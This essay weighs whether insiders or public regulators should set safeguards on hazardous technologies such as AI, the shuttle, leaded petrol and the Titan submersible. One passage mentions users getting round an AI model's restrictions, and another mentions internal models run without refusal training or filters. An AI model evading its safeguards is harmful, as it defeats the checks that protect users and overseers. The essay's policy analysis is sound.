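# Insiders or outside regulators: who should set the safeguards on dangerous technologies?

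## What is the dispute about?

The dispute is over whether insiders or outside regulators should set the safeguards on technologies that can hurt people. Insiders are the people and firms that design, build or run a technology. They usually know most about it, but they also gain from its use. An outside regulator is a public body that has legal power over the technology and no stake in selling it, but usually knows less about it. A safeguard here is any measure that aims to lower the chance or size of harm, from a guard on a blade to an outright ban. People have had this argument over cars, medicines, chemicals and reactors, and since 2023 they have had it most loudly over artificial intelligence (AI).

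Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, put the insiders' case unusually strongly on the American television programme *Meet the Press* on 14 May 2023. He said that the companies then building AI should define its boundaries, because "there's no way a non-industry person can understand what is possible". Al-Sibai's *Ex-Google CEO Says We Should Trust AI Industry to Self-Regulate* also quotes him as saying that nobody in government could get it right. He believed that early government rules are always too restrictive. Fortune (2023) reported that he preferred an agreement among the key players not to race each other to the bottom.

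A month earlier, Schmidt had made a milder claim. He told the *Australian Financial Review* that the government's response would be clumsy because very few people in government understood the subject, so industry should first try to address its own problems (Prakash 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause*). The difference matters because a government short of experts can hire some, but if nobody outside the industry can understand the technology, no outside regulator will ever be fit for the job. Both claims concern the information gap, the difference between what insiders and outsiders know about a hazard. Some legislators conceded that the gap was real. At a Senate hearing two days after Schmidt's broadcast, Senator Richard Durbin doubted that Congress could respond fast enough or with enough expertise, as PBS showed.

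Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, testified at the same hearing, and TIME published his remarks as *In the Rush to AI, We Can't Afford to Trust Big Tech*. He had founded AI companies himself, so the dispute did not divide neatly into insiders and outsiders. That June, Marcus (2023) argued the opposing position in *Controlling AI*, without naming Schmidt. He wrote that companies that set the rules on their own are unlikely to produce safe or transparent products, and added, "We would never leave the pharmaceutical industry to entirely self-regulate itself." He wanted governments to approve an AI system for large-scale release only if its benefits were shown to outweigh its risks, and to require audits by independent outsiders afterwards.

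Marcus based this on conflict of interest, a gain or loss that pulls a decision-maker away from the choice that is best for everyone affected, rather than on the bad character of executives. He had sat a few feet from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, while Altman asked the Senate for regulation, and judged him at least partly sincere. But Marcus argued that this made no difference, because Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, could race ahead whatever Altman felt. The conflict is sharpest where there is external harm, which falls on people who neither make nor buy the product. *Gary Marcus Wants to Tame Silicon Valley* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes from a later book in which Marcus gave the example of kidnapping schemes that use cloned voices. The family that receives the call may never have used an AI product.

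Both positions still have defenders, although some people have shifted position. By February 2025, Schmidt had changed his emphasis, saying that AI companies should not act without oversight while warning against too much of it, according to the BBC's *Ex-Google boss fears for AI 'Bin Laden scenario'*. Industry self-policing still has support, most visibly in the voluntary accord that AI executives signed at the White House in September 2026, described in NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). In June 2026, Marcus repeated in *The White House's shambolic AI policy* that nobody can count on the AI industry to regulate itself.

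Whether someone works in the industry is a poor guide to which side of the dispute they take. By the end of 2026 several insiders were arguing for outside regulation. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, asked for a law because only a law would bind every firm, and Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said there was no way forward without regulation. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, read such appeals as an admission that the builders trust neither themselves nor one another in an open race. David Sacks, a White House adviser, read Amodei's plan as a bid for regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees.

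### Five tasks under one name

Much of the disagreement comes from treating "setting safeguards" as a single job when it involves five tasks: finding the hazard, deciding how much risk is acceptable, designing the measure, checking that it works, and enforcing it. The same person may not be best for every task, and Marcus's own comparison to a new medicine shows why.

The maker of a product is usually the first to find its hazards. A drug company's toxicologists, for example, see liver damage in laboratory animals before anyone outside the company has heard of the compound. But a rare side effect may appear only after a hundred thousand patients have taken the drug, and doctors are then likely to notice it first. Insiders who know a product well do not always know what happens when other people use it. Schmidt made much the same point about software in remarks that MIT Sloan published, saying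 that people with similar backgrounds build tools that make sense to them without understanding how others will use them.

Deciding how much risk is acceptable is different from estimating the risk. One death in ten thousand patients might be tolerable in a cancer drug but not in a headache pill. A toxicologist can estimate the death rate, but toxicology can't determine whether that rate is acceptable. That depends on how people weigh the benefit against the deaths, and on who benefits and who dies.

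Designing the measure again requires detailed knowledge. Somebody has to choose between a lower dose, a monthly blood test and a childproof cap, and a person who has never watched patients use the product may well specify a cap that people with arthritis cannot open. Checking that the measure works takes similar skill, but the checker must also have nothing to lose by reporting a bad result, and the company's own scientists may have years of work that depend on a good one. One remedy is a third-party audit, a check by someone outside both the firm and the regulator.

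Enforcement depends mostly on power. A trade association can expel a member that breaks its code, but it cannot stop the expelled firm from selling. A state can fine the firm, recall the product or close the plant.

Someone could thus agree with Schmidt about finding hazards and designing measures, and with Marcus about acceptable risk and enforcement, without contradicting either. The harder cases are those where these tasks cannot be separated, because an official who cannot follow the evidence on a hazard will also struggle to judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

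### From self-regulation to state ownership

Societies have divided these tasks in many ways. The arrangements range from self-regulation, in which a firm or industry writes and enforces its own safety rules, to state ownership of the technology, in which there is no private insider to regulate.

| Arrangement | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | Firms write the rules and enforce them on themselves | Chemical makers run their own safety programme, Responsible Care |
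| Industry body | Firms fund a common body that makes rules and disciplines members, sometimes under public supervision | American stockbrokers answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority |
| Firm-written plan, with a regulator's check | The firm writes a safety case, an argument with evidence that its system is safe enough, and the regulator accepts or rejects it | Operators of British offshore oil platforms submit safety cases |
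| Detailed public standards | The regulator writes the requirement and firms meet it | US rules fix the force that a car's seat-belt anchorages must withstand |
| Licensing | Nobody may build or operate without prior permission | An American utility needs a federal licence to run a reactor |
| State ownership | The state holds and controls the technology itself | The US government owns the country's nuclear warheads |

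The steps in the table differ mainly in who has the final say, and each is not necessarily stricter than the one before. A lax licensing office can demand less than a determined industry body, and real arrangements often combine several rows.

AI companies' proposals for their own governance cover much of this range. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the policy statements of five developers. Meta's position is the closest to self-regulation. It rejects government review before release, but would lend the government partly trained models and technical staff during training. Google proposes an industry-funded body under government supervision, to which developers would certify their own models before releasing a much more capable one. Anthropic wants a new agency that could test frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the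 day) and block a release that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Microsoft, in a 2023 blueprint, proposed licences for releasing such models and for the data centres that train them.

The five tasks help in comparing these plans, since two that sound alike can hand over quite different things. Meta's offer would narrow the information gap without changing who decides on a release. OpenAI's proposal would build up an existing federal centre as the government's main testing body but leaves open whether the centre could halt a release, so the government might check without being able to enforce anything. Under Google's plan, outside auditors would at first look mainly at whether a company had followed its own stated process. This would help catch broken promises but do little to test whether the promises were good enough, since a firm that faithfully followed a poor procedure would pass.

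### The two arguments

Those who would let insiders set the safeguards argue that a safeguard helps only if it fits the hazard, and that fitting it requires knowing in detail how the technology fails. Insiders learn this through their work, from test results, near misses and abandoned designs that are never made public. A regulator learns of these late and second-hand, and the product may have changed by the time it has drafted a rule. Outside rules will therefore tend to miss real dangers and forbid harmless things. Forbidding harmless things can also hurt people, by delaying a useful product for years. Insiders have their own reasons for care, since an accident can ruin a firm's reputation and bring lawsuits. On this view, the people who understand the technology should decide on its safeguards, and where one careless firm might undercut the rest, the firms can agree on common limits.

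The argument from conflicts of interest is that insiders get the revenue, salary or scientific credit when a technology goes ahead, but suffer only part of the harm when it goes wrong. An insider who follows that interest will accept more risk than is best for everyone, however well he or she understands the hazard. Greater knowledge may even help the insider play down a danger that outsiders cannot check. Competition adds to the pressure. A firm that delays a product for safety's sake can lose the market to one that does not, so managers who would rather wait end up hurrying. On this view, decisions about safeguards should rest with a body that has nothing to sell and answers to the people who bear the harm.

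The two sides can accept each other's facts. Schmidt, while arguing for industry's lead, told his interviewer in April 2023 that companies might rush to release products without knowing what they were doing. Marcus, while arguing for government's lead, wants technically well-informed oversight, and in June 2026 he attacked an American export order that had led to the shutdown of two Anthropic models. He wrote that officials had apparently panicked on learning that users could get round one model's restrictions, a weakness that essentially all such models share. Each man accepts much of the other's premise, but they disagree about how much industry's bias and regulators' lack of knowledge matter, and how far anyone can correct them. The open questions are whether a regulator can learn enough to do better than a biased expert, and whether anything short of a regulator can hold the bias in check.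 The answers could easily depend on how dangerous the technology is.

### Competence and the right to decide

The dispute is also about who is entitled to choose the safeguards, and knowing who would choose best does not settle that. A surgeon knows the odds of an operation far better than the patient does, but must still ask the patient's permission. The surgeon's knowledge is a reason for the patient to listen to the advice, but it does not give the surgeon a right to operate if the patient refuses.

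The distinction matters most when a technology can harm people who don't use it. A climber who buys a rope accepts some risk that it will break, at least if the seller was honest about that risk, but a family living downwind of a chemical works has not agreed to the danger, however competent the plant's engineers are. Schmidt told the BBC in 2025 that technology leaders do understand the impact they are having, but "they might make a different values judgment than the government would make". If he is right, closing the information gap would settle only part of the dispute. Two parties with the same facts could still disagree about how many accidents a benefit is worth, and the insider's expertise would be no reason to prefer the insider's answer.

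Individual consent is too strict a test for a whole society, because nearly everything people do puts some risk on others. If each person who might suffer held a veto, nobody could drive a car or build a dam. In practice, elected governments set the limits on behalf of everyone exposed. This is the usual reason for letting a public body decide how much risk is acceptable, even where its officials know less than the engineers.

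The argument from public consent also has limits. A government represents its own voters, but a hazard that crosses borders also affects people who never elected that government. A regulator that isn't accountable to anyone in particular has little more claim to consent than a company does. Officials can also have every right to set a limit and still set a bad one out of ignorance, leaving the people they represent to bear the consequences. The right to decide may therefore belong with the public while much of the work of finding hazards and designing measures stays with insiders. The public's representatives would then depend on insiders for accurate information, even though insiders may profit from distorting it.

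## What do the builders know that outsiders do not?

The case for letting insiders set the safeguards rests on what they learn from working with a technology every day. Hardly anyone denies that insiders have this knowledge, but people disagree about how much of it they can share with outside regulators, and about whether the difficulty of sharing it is a good reason to let insiders decide.

### Knowledge that stays put

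In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Hayek (1945) gave the classic account of why knowledge is hard to collect, though he was criticizing central economic planning, not safety rules. He distinguished scientific knowledge, which consists of general rules, from knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which steamers are half-empty or which machine is standing idle. A central authority works from statistics, which lump together items that differ in place and quality. Those differences may be decisive in a particular case, so Hayek wanted such decisions left to the "man on the spot". In a chemical plant, that might be the operator who knows that one valve sticks in cold weather, whereas a national table of valve failures would include it only as one of thousands.

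Hayek claimed less than the industry's defenders need. He allowed that well-chosen experts might command the best scientific knowledge, though someone would have to choose them well. He also thought that others could use local knowledge if the person who held it actively cooperated, which leaves room for a regulator who works closely with a plant's staff. He described delegating planning to organised industries as monopoly. A trade association that writes one code for all its members is a central authority working from summaries, and the person with local knowledge is more likely to be a shift worker than the chief executive who testifies in Washington.

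Other knowledge stays with the builders because they cannot put it into words. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) gives the example of cyclists, who keep their balance without being able to say how. Medical students can memorise the symptoms of a disease, but they learn to recognise it only at the bedside. Studies of movement can identify some parts of a skill, but a learner who has mastered those parts must still find the knack of combining them. Polanyi later wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell." If an engineer's sense that a machine is running badly is knowledge of this sort, an agency that relies on written reports will miss it, even if the firm is honest.

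The sociologists Mackenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, found that building nuclear weapons takes engineering skills that no document can supply. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet designers took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. A shortage of plutonium explains part of the delay, but the designers also had to develop the necessary skills themselves. Fifty years later, American weapons designers told the two sociologists that computer programs of up to a million lines had still not replaced human judgement.

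This gives some support to Schmidt's claim that nobody outside an industry can understand what is possible. But people take tacit knowledge with them when they change jobs, so a regulator that hires experienced designers gets part of it, though perhaps not all. Several British scientists had worked on the American bomb, yet Britain took longer to copy it than the Americans had taken to build it. An inspector's job is easier than a builder's, however, because recognising a bad design takes less skill than producing a good one.

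### Shavell's four tests

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, made the difference in knowledge one of four tests for choosing between two ways of controlling accidents. Under liability, a firm chooses its own precautions and pays damages if it hurts someone. Under regulation, a public authority sets the precautions in advance. The tests are:

- **Difference in knowledge.** If the firm knows more than the authority about the risk and the cost of reducing it, and expects to pay for any harm, it will probably choose better precautions than an official would.
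- **Ability to pay.** A firm that could do more damage than it could ever pay for has too little to fear from a court, which favours regulation.
- **Chance of escaping suit.** Victims may not know who harmed them, or may fall ill decades later. This too favours regulation.
- **Administrative costs.** Courts act only after someone has come to harm, while a regulator must inspect careful and careless firms alike. This often favours liability, though a flood of lawsuits can cost more than an inspectorate.

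In this scheme, the firm's better knowledge is a reason to let it decide only because the firm will have to pay for its mistakes. The knowledge test therefore does not support an industry that sets its own safeguards but does not pay for its failures. Hayek similarly relied on prices to carry scattered knowledge between strangers. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise without needing to know why, but a danger to bystanders has no price until a court or a government sets one.

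The tests can also conflict. The developer of a voice-cloning program may understand it far better than any official, but a family cheated by a cloned voice may never learn which program the criminals used. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), finds that neither liability nor regulation alone brings risk down to the right level. Regulators make mistakes because they know too little, and liability is too weak because some injurers escape suit or cannot pay. Using both generally does better than using either alone. On this model, regulators' lack of information will lead them to make errors, which have to be weighed against the errors of leaving firms alone.

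### Failures, fixes and plans

Insiders may know better than outsiders how a system fails, what a repair would cost and what is coming next. Outsiders can catch up much more easily on some of these than on others.

The American space shuttle shows how builders can know about failures and repairs that outsiders do not see. After the shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, the physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated. His appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, describes warnings that only people close to the programme could have seen, while the public saw successful launches. On earlier flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. Turbine blades had also cracked in engine tests, once after 1,900 seconds of running, though another engine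 ran for 4,200 seconds without any cracks.

The cost of a repair can also depend on how a machine was developed, which is just as hard for outsiders to see. Feynman explained that makers of aircraft engines usually test the materials first, then the parts, and then the whole engine, so they find most faults while they are still cheap to correct. The shuttle's designers put its main engine together all at once. As a result, even a simple change, such as a new shape for the turbine housing, might be impossible without redesigning the entire engine. An official who ordered a new housing could easily have thought the change was minor. Outsiders also find claims about cost hard to check, and a firm that doesn't want to make a change has a reason to exaggerate the cost.

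In AI, builders probably have the greatest advantage over outsiders in knowing what is coming next. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines the use of AI models inside the companies that develop them. Such a model may run without the refusal training and filters of the public version. Staff may let it change code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. It may also help build its successor. In 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. People who work with internal models therefore see early what the public will encounter later. After a company releases a model, outsiders can learn about it from users' complaints and from the researchers and competitors who study it, but they have none of these sources for an internal model.

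Regulators normally establish that the law covers an activity, then demand information about it, then judge whether the firm has complied. Kwon and Casper point out that with internal models, the facts needed to establish jurisdiction include how much computing power went into training, what the model can do and how staff use it. Regulators have no power to demand those facts until they have established jurisdiction.

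The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill two senators introduced in September 2025, would require developers of advanced systems to hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) on request. But officials cannot send a request to a company if they do not know the law covers it. The bill's ban on deploying a non-compliant system applies only once the system leaves the developer's custody. A company could therefore break the law by using a very capable model internally for years, and officials would not find out unless an employee spoke up or the company released the model. New York's RAISE Act solves part of the problem by making large developers register, so the state knows whom to ask but not which models they are running.

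Even accurate information goes out of date quickly. Kwon and Casper imagine a developer that assesses a model in January, then fine-tunes it daily and adds tools throughout February. By March the model may be considerably more capable, yet the developer decides whether any single change was large enough to report.

All this is strong evidence that insiders know things about AI that regulators do not, but weaker evidence that regulators could not learn them. American nuclear inspectors work on site with access to monitoring data, and drug companies must submit their trial protocols to the Food and Drug Administration before testing begins. Officials in those fields know more because legislators gave them access. Schmidt argued that outsiders cannot understand the technology, but AI regulators have had no chance to try. Access would not make an official competent, and companies have real trade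 secrets to protect, but a legislature can narrow a knowledge gap that comes from lack of access.

### What Exxon knew and what it told the public

The oil company Exxon is a well-known example of an insider that understood a hazard early. To measure how well the company understood it, Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, reviewed 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by company scientists. They found 16 projections of global temperature in 12 documents dating from 1977 to 2003. The company's scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of these projections and taken the other four from outside research. The researchers compared each projection with the temperatures that followed, up to 2019 or the projection's last year.

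The researchers compared forecasts with observations in two ways. One measured warming over time. The other measured warming against the change in radiative forcing, the extra heating that greenhouse gases cause, and scaled the result to a doubling of carbon dioxide. This adjustment matters because a forecaster can understand the climate perfectly and still misjudge how much fuel people will burn. A projection passed if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between forecast and observation included zero. Ten of the 16 projections passed on warming over time and 12 passed on the adjusted measure. When the researchers counted each graph or table once, instead of counting every emissions scenario in it, ten of 12 passed on warming over time and nine of 12 on the adjusted measure. The share of accurate projections was between 63% and 83%, depending on the method.

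They also gave each projection a skill score, which compares its error with the error of predicting no warming. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and one that does worse than predicting no warming scores below zero. The company's own models averaged 72% on warming over time and 75% on the adjusted measure. The forecasts that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66% on warming over time.

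Exxon's scientists forecast global warming well, but no better than outsiders did. Their average forecast of 0.20°C of warming per decade matched those of independent academic and government models, within the margin of uncertainty. Academic co-authors had also worked on the models behind 11 of the company's 12 in-house projections. An oil company knows a great deal about drilling and refining, but it is no better placed than a university to study the atmosphere. However, outsiders did not know what the company itself believed.

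Exxon's public statements about warming were misleading. Its scientists had predicted that human-caused warming would become detectable in about 2000, give or take five years. In 2000 the chief executive, Lee Raymond, wrote that science could not yet confirm that burning fossil fuels had caused any significant warming. An internal briefing from 1982, with a projection that later received a skill score of 82%, was labelled for authorised company use only. Five of the 12 documents were peer-reviewed papers, so the company did not hide all of its research. Supran and colleagues disclose that two of them have given expert input to some of the lawsuits against oil companies. This is a reason for caution about their account of the company's motives, but the temperature comparisons don't depend on that account. A government that had followed Exxon's public advice on climate policy would have gained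 nothing from its scientists' skill at forecasting.

### Which insiders?

The shuttle's insiders did not even agree with one another. Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. He also collected estimates of the risk from the main engines alone:

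| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Feynman made a rough estimate of the risk from the shuttle's main engines. They had run for about 250,000 seconds and failed seriously about 16 times, with only three of those failures in the second half of that time. He thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. Each engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so he put the risk at 1 in 500 per engine per flight, not counting problems that engineers knew about but had not yet solved. NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights when the programme ended in 2011, neither because of a main engine. The working engineers' overall estimate of 1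 in 100 was about right, while the managers' estimate was off by a factor of more than a thousand.

The managers knew that gas had eroded the rubber rings to a depth of a third of their radius. In an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that the designers had never meant the rings to erode at all. If a crack runs a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, the bridge has no safety factor, even if it is still standing. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, did better with a much cruder method that required launch records but no knowledge of booster joints. He counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was fairer for mature rockets, and that special care might bring the figure below 1 in 100.

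The argument from insiders' knowledge has a serious problem, because it depends on what engineers learn by working with the machine, while managers usually make an organisation's final decisions. Feynman suggested that NASA's managers had either exaggerated the shuttle's reliability to keep their government funding or sincerely believed their own figure because they communicated so badly with their engineers. In either case, the engineers' knowledge did not inform the decision. NASA is a public agency, so public ownership did not prevent the failure.

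Feynman praised how NASA checked the shuttle's flight software. A separate group of insiders, whose job was to find faults, treated the programmers as adversaries, tested their work as a customer would, and took any error it found very seriously.

Doctors are likely to notice a drug's rare side effects before its maker does, and those who treat stab wounds learn things about knives that a knife maker has no occasion to learn. Part of this knowledge is the bedside skill that Polanyi described. Likewise, a bank's fraud team may see a pattern in voice-cloning scams long before the developer of the cloning software does. Such people are also on the spot in Hayek's sense, though they work for neither the builder nor the regulator. A builder who sets the safeguards alone has to collect their knowledge from outside the firm, which will be about as hard as it is for a regulator to collect the builder's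 knowledge.

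## Why might the people who know most still choose badly?

People can know about a hazard and still not act on it, as the gap between NASA's engineers and its managers showed. A conflict of interest can make a precaution worth less to a firm, so that it spends too little on safety even when its information is accurate. It can also distort that information, because people who gain from a technology tend to believe good news about it, pay for research that is likely to produce more, and lose patience with colleagues who disagree. This distortion weakens the case for letting insiders decide more than underspending does, since their knowledge was the reason for trusting them. Officials have conflicts of interest too, but they do not usually earn more when a product sells.

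### Harm that the firm will never pay for

The simplest reason is that the harm may fall on other people. Suppose a factory could spend $1 million on a filter that would spare its neighbours $3 million in medical bills. If the neighbours cannot sue, the filter earns the factory nothing, so a manager who looks only at the accounts will not buy it. This can happen even when the manager understands the harm and is no more callous than most people. Liability is the usual remedy, because a factory that has to pay the $3 million will buy the filter, but a court cannot collect more than a firm has.

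Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out what follows from that limit. Someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage will treat the accident as a $30,000 loss, since nobody can collect the rest. The gap widens as the possible disaster grows. Take a firm worth $1 billion that runs a 1% risk of causing $100 billion in harm, and that could halve the risk with a safeguard costing $100 million:

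| | Society | The firm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the safeguard | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Expected loss with the safeguard | $500 million | $5 million |
| Saving | $500 million | $5 million |
| Cost of the safeguard | $100 million | $100 million |
| Net result of buying it | Gain of $400 million | Loss of $95 million |

The firm declines the safeguard because it would pay at most $5 million for a measure that saves society $500 million. The safeguard would pay for itself only if the firm had assets of at least $20 billion. Better information would not help much. If the firm's engineers discovered that the risk was 10%, halving it would save society $5 billion but the firm only $50 million, so the firm would still decline.

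The same limit leads firms into businesses they should stay out of. Even with the safeguard, this activity costs society $600 million in precautions and expected harm, so it is worth doing only if its benefits exceed that. But the firm skips the safeguard and expects to lose only $10 million, so it will go ahead for any profit above that. Shavell's own example is an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of doing billions of dollars of damage.

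Shavell found that the problem is milder under a negligence rule, which makes a firm pay only if it took less than proper care. Buying the safeguard then frees the firm from all liability, so it saves the full $10 million instead of half. In the example, a firm worth $10 billion would now buy the safeguard, but a firm worth $1 billion still would not. A court must also decide what proper care was, which outsiders may find hard to do.

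Few firms in this position would choose to buy insurance to close the gap. Full cover at a fair price would cost $1 billion, the firm's entire worth, and 99% of the premium would go towards harm the firm would not otherwise pay for. A government can make insurance compulsory or require a minimum level of assets. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) found that such rules can improve firms' decisions but may also shut out poorer firms that ought to be allowed to operate. Compulsory insurance tends to make firms more careful if the insurer can see how careful they are, and less careful if it cannot. The insurer of a new technology may therefore face much the same information gap as a regulator.

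Competition can rush even managers who would rather wait. It also makes delay look more harmful than it is. The sales that a cautious firm loses go to its rival, which hurts the firm but hardly hurts society. Managers who count those sales in full will overestimate the harm of waiting, even if they have estimated the danger correctly.

### Leaded petrol and the control of evidence

Leaded petrol harmed the public on a national scale, and the industry that sold it paid for most of the research into it. In 1921 researchers discovered that tetraethyl lead stopped car engines from knocking, and petrol containing it went on sale in 1923. Workers at plants in New Jersey and Ohio then fell ill, and some died. The makers suspended sales on 5 May 1925, and two weeks later the US Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, opened a conference on whether the additive endangered the public. He told the participants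 that no federal law gave his service power over such substances, even if they proved harmful.

*Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"* (Nriagu, 1998) is openly hostile to the industry but quotes heavily from the record. General Motors hired a young physician, Robert Kehoe, in 1924 to investigate the hazards at the plants, and by the time of the conference he was a consultant to the Ethyl Corporation, which owned the patents. Kehoe promised that if anyone showed an actual danger to the public, the company would stop distributing leaded petrol "from that moment". He argued that until then, nobody should discard such a useful product on the basis of opinion. Kehoe's rule prevailed over the opposite one, proposed by a New York hospital doctor, under which the company would withhold the fuel until someone had shown conclusively that it was not poisonous.

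The rule suited Ethyl whether or not leaded petrol was harmful, though it sounded reasonable and the critics did have little evidence in 1925. The company would have been right to sell a harmless product, and it could sell a harmful one until someone proved the harm, which would take a long time because slow poisoning is hard to trace to its cause.

Much then depended on who looked for the proof. A publicly funded committee of seven experts reported in January 1926 that there were "at present no good grounds" for a ban. It also warned that wider use might eventually cause chronic disease, and asked that the research continue. The Public Health Service declined to pay for more research and accepted Kehoe's advice that the industry should pay for it. Ethyl adopted the recommended protections for its workers, whose deaths had interrupted its sales. Nobody did anything about the public's exposure,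 which the company could have reduced only by selling less lead.

The industry built and equipped a laboratory for Kehoe at the University of Cincinnati, financed most of his research and paid all but $1 a year of his salary. In 1966 he told a Senate hearing that the makers and distributors of the additives had sponsored most of the research on lead in the general population. According to *Round and Round It Goes*, a history of research on childhood lead poisoning, the industry and Kehoe in particular dominated American work on lead after the early 1920s. Elsewhere, governments acted on what doctors already knew, and by 1934 nine countries had decided to ban or restrict leaded paint.

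Kehoe could have made his mistake even with accurate data. He measured how much lead volunteers took in and excreted, found that the two usually balanced, and concluded that some lead in the body was normal. He put the safe limit in air at about 100 micrograms per cubic metre, and held that small children did not develop lead poisoning below 80 micrograms per 100 grams of blood. But the people he measured lived in a country where lead was already widespread, and he had no unexposed population to compare them with.

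Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, supplied the comparison from outside medicine by estimating how much lead there would have been without industry. In 1965 he published his finding that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount. City air contained more than 1 microgram per cubic metre, about 2,000 times the pre-industrial level of 0.0005. The lead levels Kehoe had called normal were therefore typical, but far above natural levels. Patterson also argued that obvious lead poisoning was the far end of a continuous scale, and that lower doses might do damage that doctors could not easily detect or trace to lead. At the 1966 hearing, Kehoe testified that there was no reasonable basis for anxiety about lead in the air, while Patterson accused health agencies of violating their duty by deciding such questions together with the industry.

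Nriagu credits Patterson with the first effective challenge to Kehoe, about 40 years after the conference. By the early 1970s Americans were burning more than 270,000 tons of lead a year in petrol, and between 1926 and 1985 they burned over 6 million tons. The 1926 committee was publicly funded and still found no grounds for a ban, so independence alone had not been enough. The committee did ask for the long-term study that might have caught its error, but that work went to the people with the most to lose from the findings.

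This case weakens the insiders' argument more than Exxon's does. Exxon's scientists had understood the climate, so a government with access to their files would have learned the truth. But a government that had read every file in Kehoe's laboratory would probably have been reassured. Access to insiders' knowledge is much less useful when the insiders have had decades to choose which questions to ask.

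### The *Titan* and the people who objected

OceanGate, a small American company, took paying customers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in its submersible *Titan*. On 18 June 2023 the *Titan* imploded at a depth of about 3,350 metres, killing all five people on board, including the chief executive, Stockton Rush, who was piloting it. The submersible's hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder with titanium ends. Deep-diving craft normally have steel or titanium hulls, usually spherical because a sphere resists pressure best.

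A submersible's owner can have it classed, which means that a private classification society checks its design and construction against published rules. Owners pay these societies, which also creates a conflict of interest, but OceanGate refused even this check. OceanGate (2019) argued on its blog that approval could take years because no standards existed for designs like its own, and that "bringing an outside entity up to speed on every innovation" was incompatible with innovating quickly. It pointed to private space companies that relied on "experienced inside experts" instead. Schmidt made the same argument about AI. Patrick Lahey, who builds submersibles at a rival firm, said in a statement to a House of Representatives committee that OceanGate's craft could not have been classed, and that any peer review would have disqualified the hull material. Lahey had a commercial interest in saying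 so, but OceanGate's own staff had raised similar doubts.

The US Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) describes how OceanGate treated a director who raised safety concerns about its submersible, *Titan*. In January 2018 the director of marine operations listed 26 components of the first *Titan* that needed attention, and he argued for more tests of the hull before anyone dived in it. At a meeting the next day, Stockton Rush, the chief executive, said the director's view of how to proceed correctly was "fundamentally opposite" to his own. The company fired the director four days later. When he complained to the federal workplace-safety agency that this was retaliation, OceanGate sued him for sharing confidential information with it. The agency had a backlog and never began its investigation, and in December he withdrew the complaint, exhausted by the legal fight.

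In April 2019 an experienced submersible pilot on a test dive heard noises like gunshots from one part of the hull and warned Rush that it might be defective. The director of engineering refused to approve that summer's dives to the *Titanic*. In May a company pilot shone a torch behind the lining and found a crack about four feet long. OceanGate wrote to its customers that the expedition could not go ahead because its support ship had withdrawn, and did not mention the crack. In July it fired the director of engineering.

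OceanGate built a second hull and began taking passengers to the *Titanic* in 2021, after 11 test dives that went no deeper than 170 metres. In July 2022, people on board heard a loud bang as the *Titan* neared the surface. Sensors recorded a lasting change in how the hull deformed under pressure, but the company plotted the readings against time instead of depth, which hid the change. One of the company's directors told a contractor who had passed on passengers' worries that she had a bad attitude and lacked "an explorer mindset", and OceanGate sent her home early. Some employees of AI companies have similarly complained that their companies overrode warnings.

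By 2023 the company was running out of money. It had asked staff to go without pay for a time, and Rush had advanced it $1.85 million in less than a year. It had already spent customers' fees on running costs, so it badly needed to dive. It left the submersible outdoors for much of a Canadian winter and didn't buy a cover it was offered for $1,750. It also left the post of director of engineering empty, and the US Coast Guard judged that this removed someone who might have stopped the dives.

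It is harder to say whether Rush knew that the hull was failing. The Coast Guard's investigators concluded that OceanGate had not reviewed the alarming data, had misunderstood it or had wilfully ignored it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2025) called the company's analysis of the data flawed and, according to Fatimah (2025) in *Titan sub imploded due to engineering flaws*, found that OceanGate was unaware of the damage. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* adds that the company did not know how long the hull would survive repeated dives, and that power dynamics and psychological factors had hindered its risk management.

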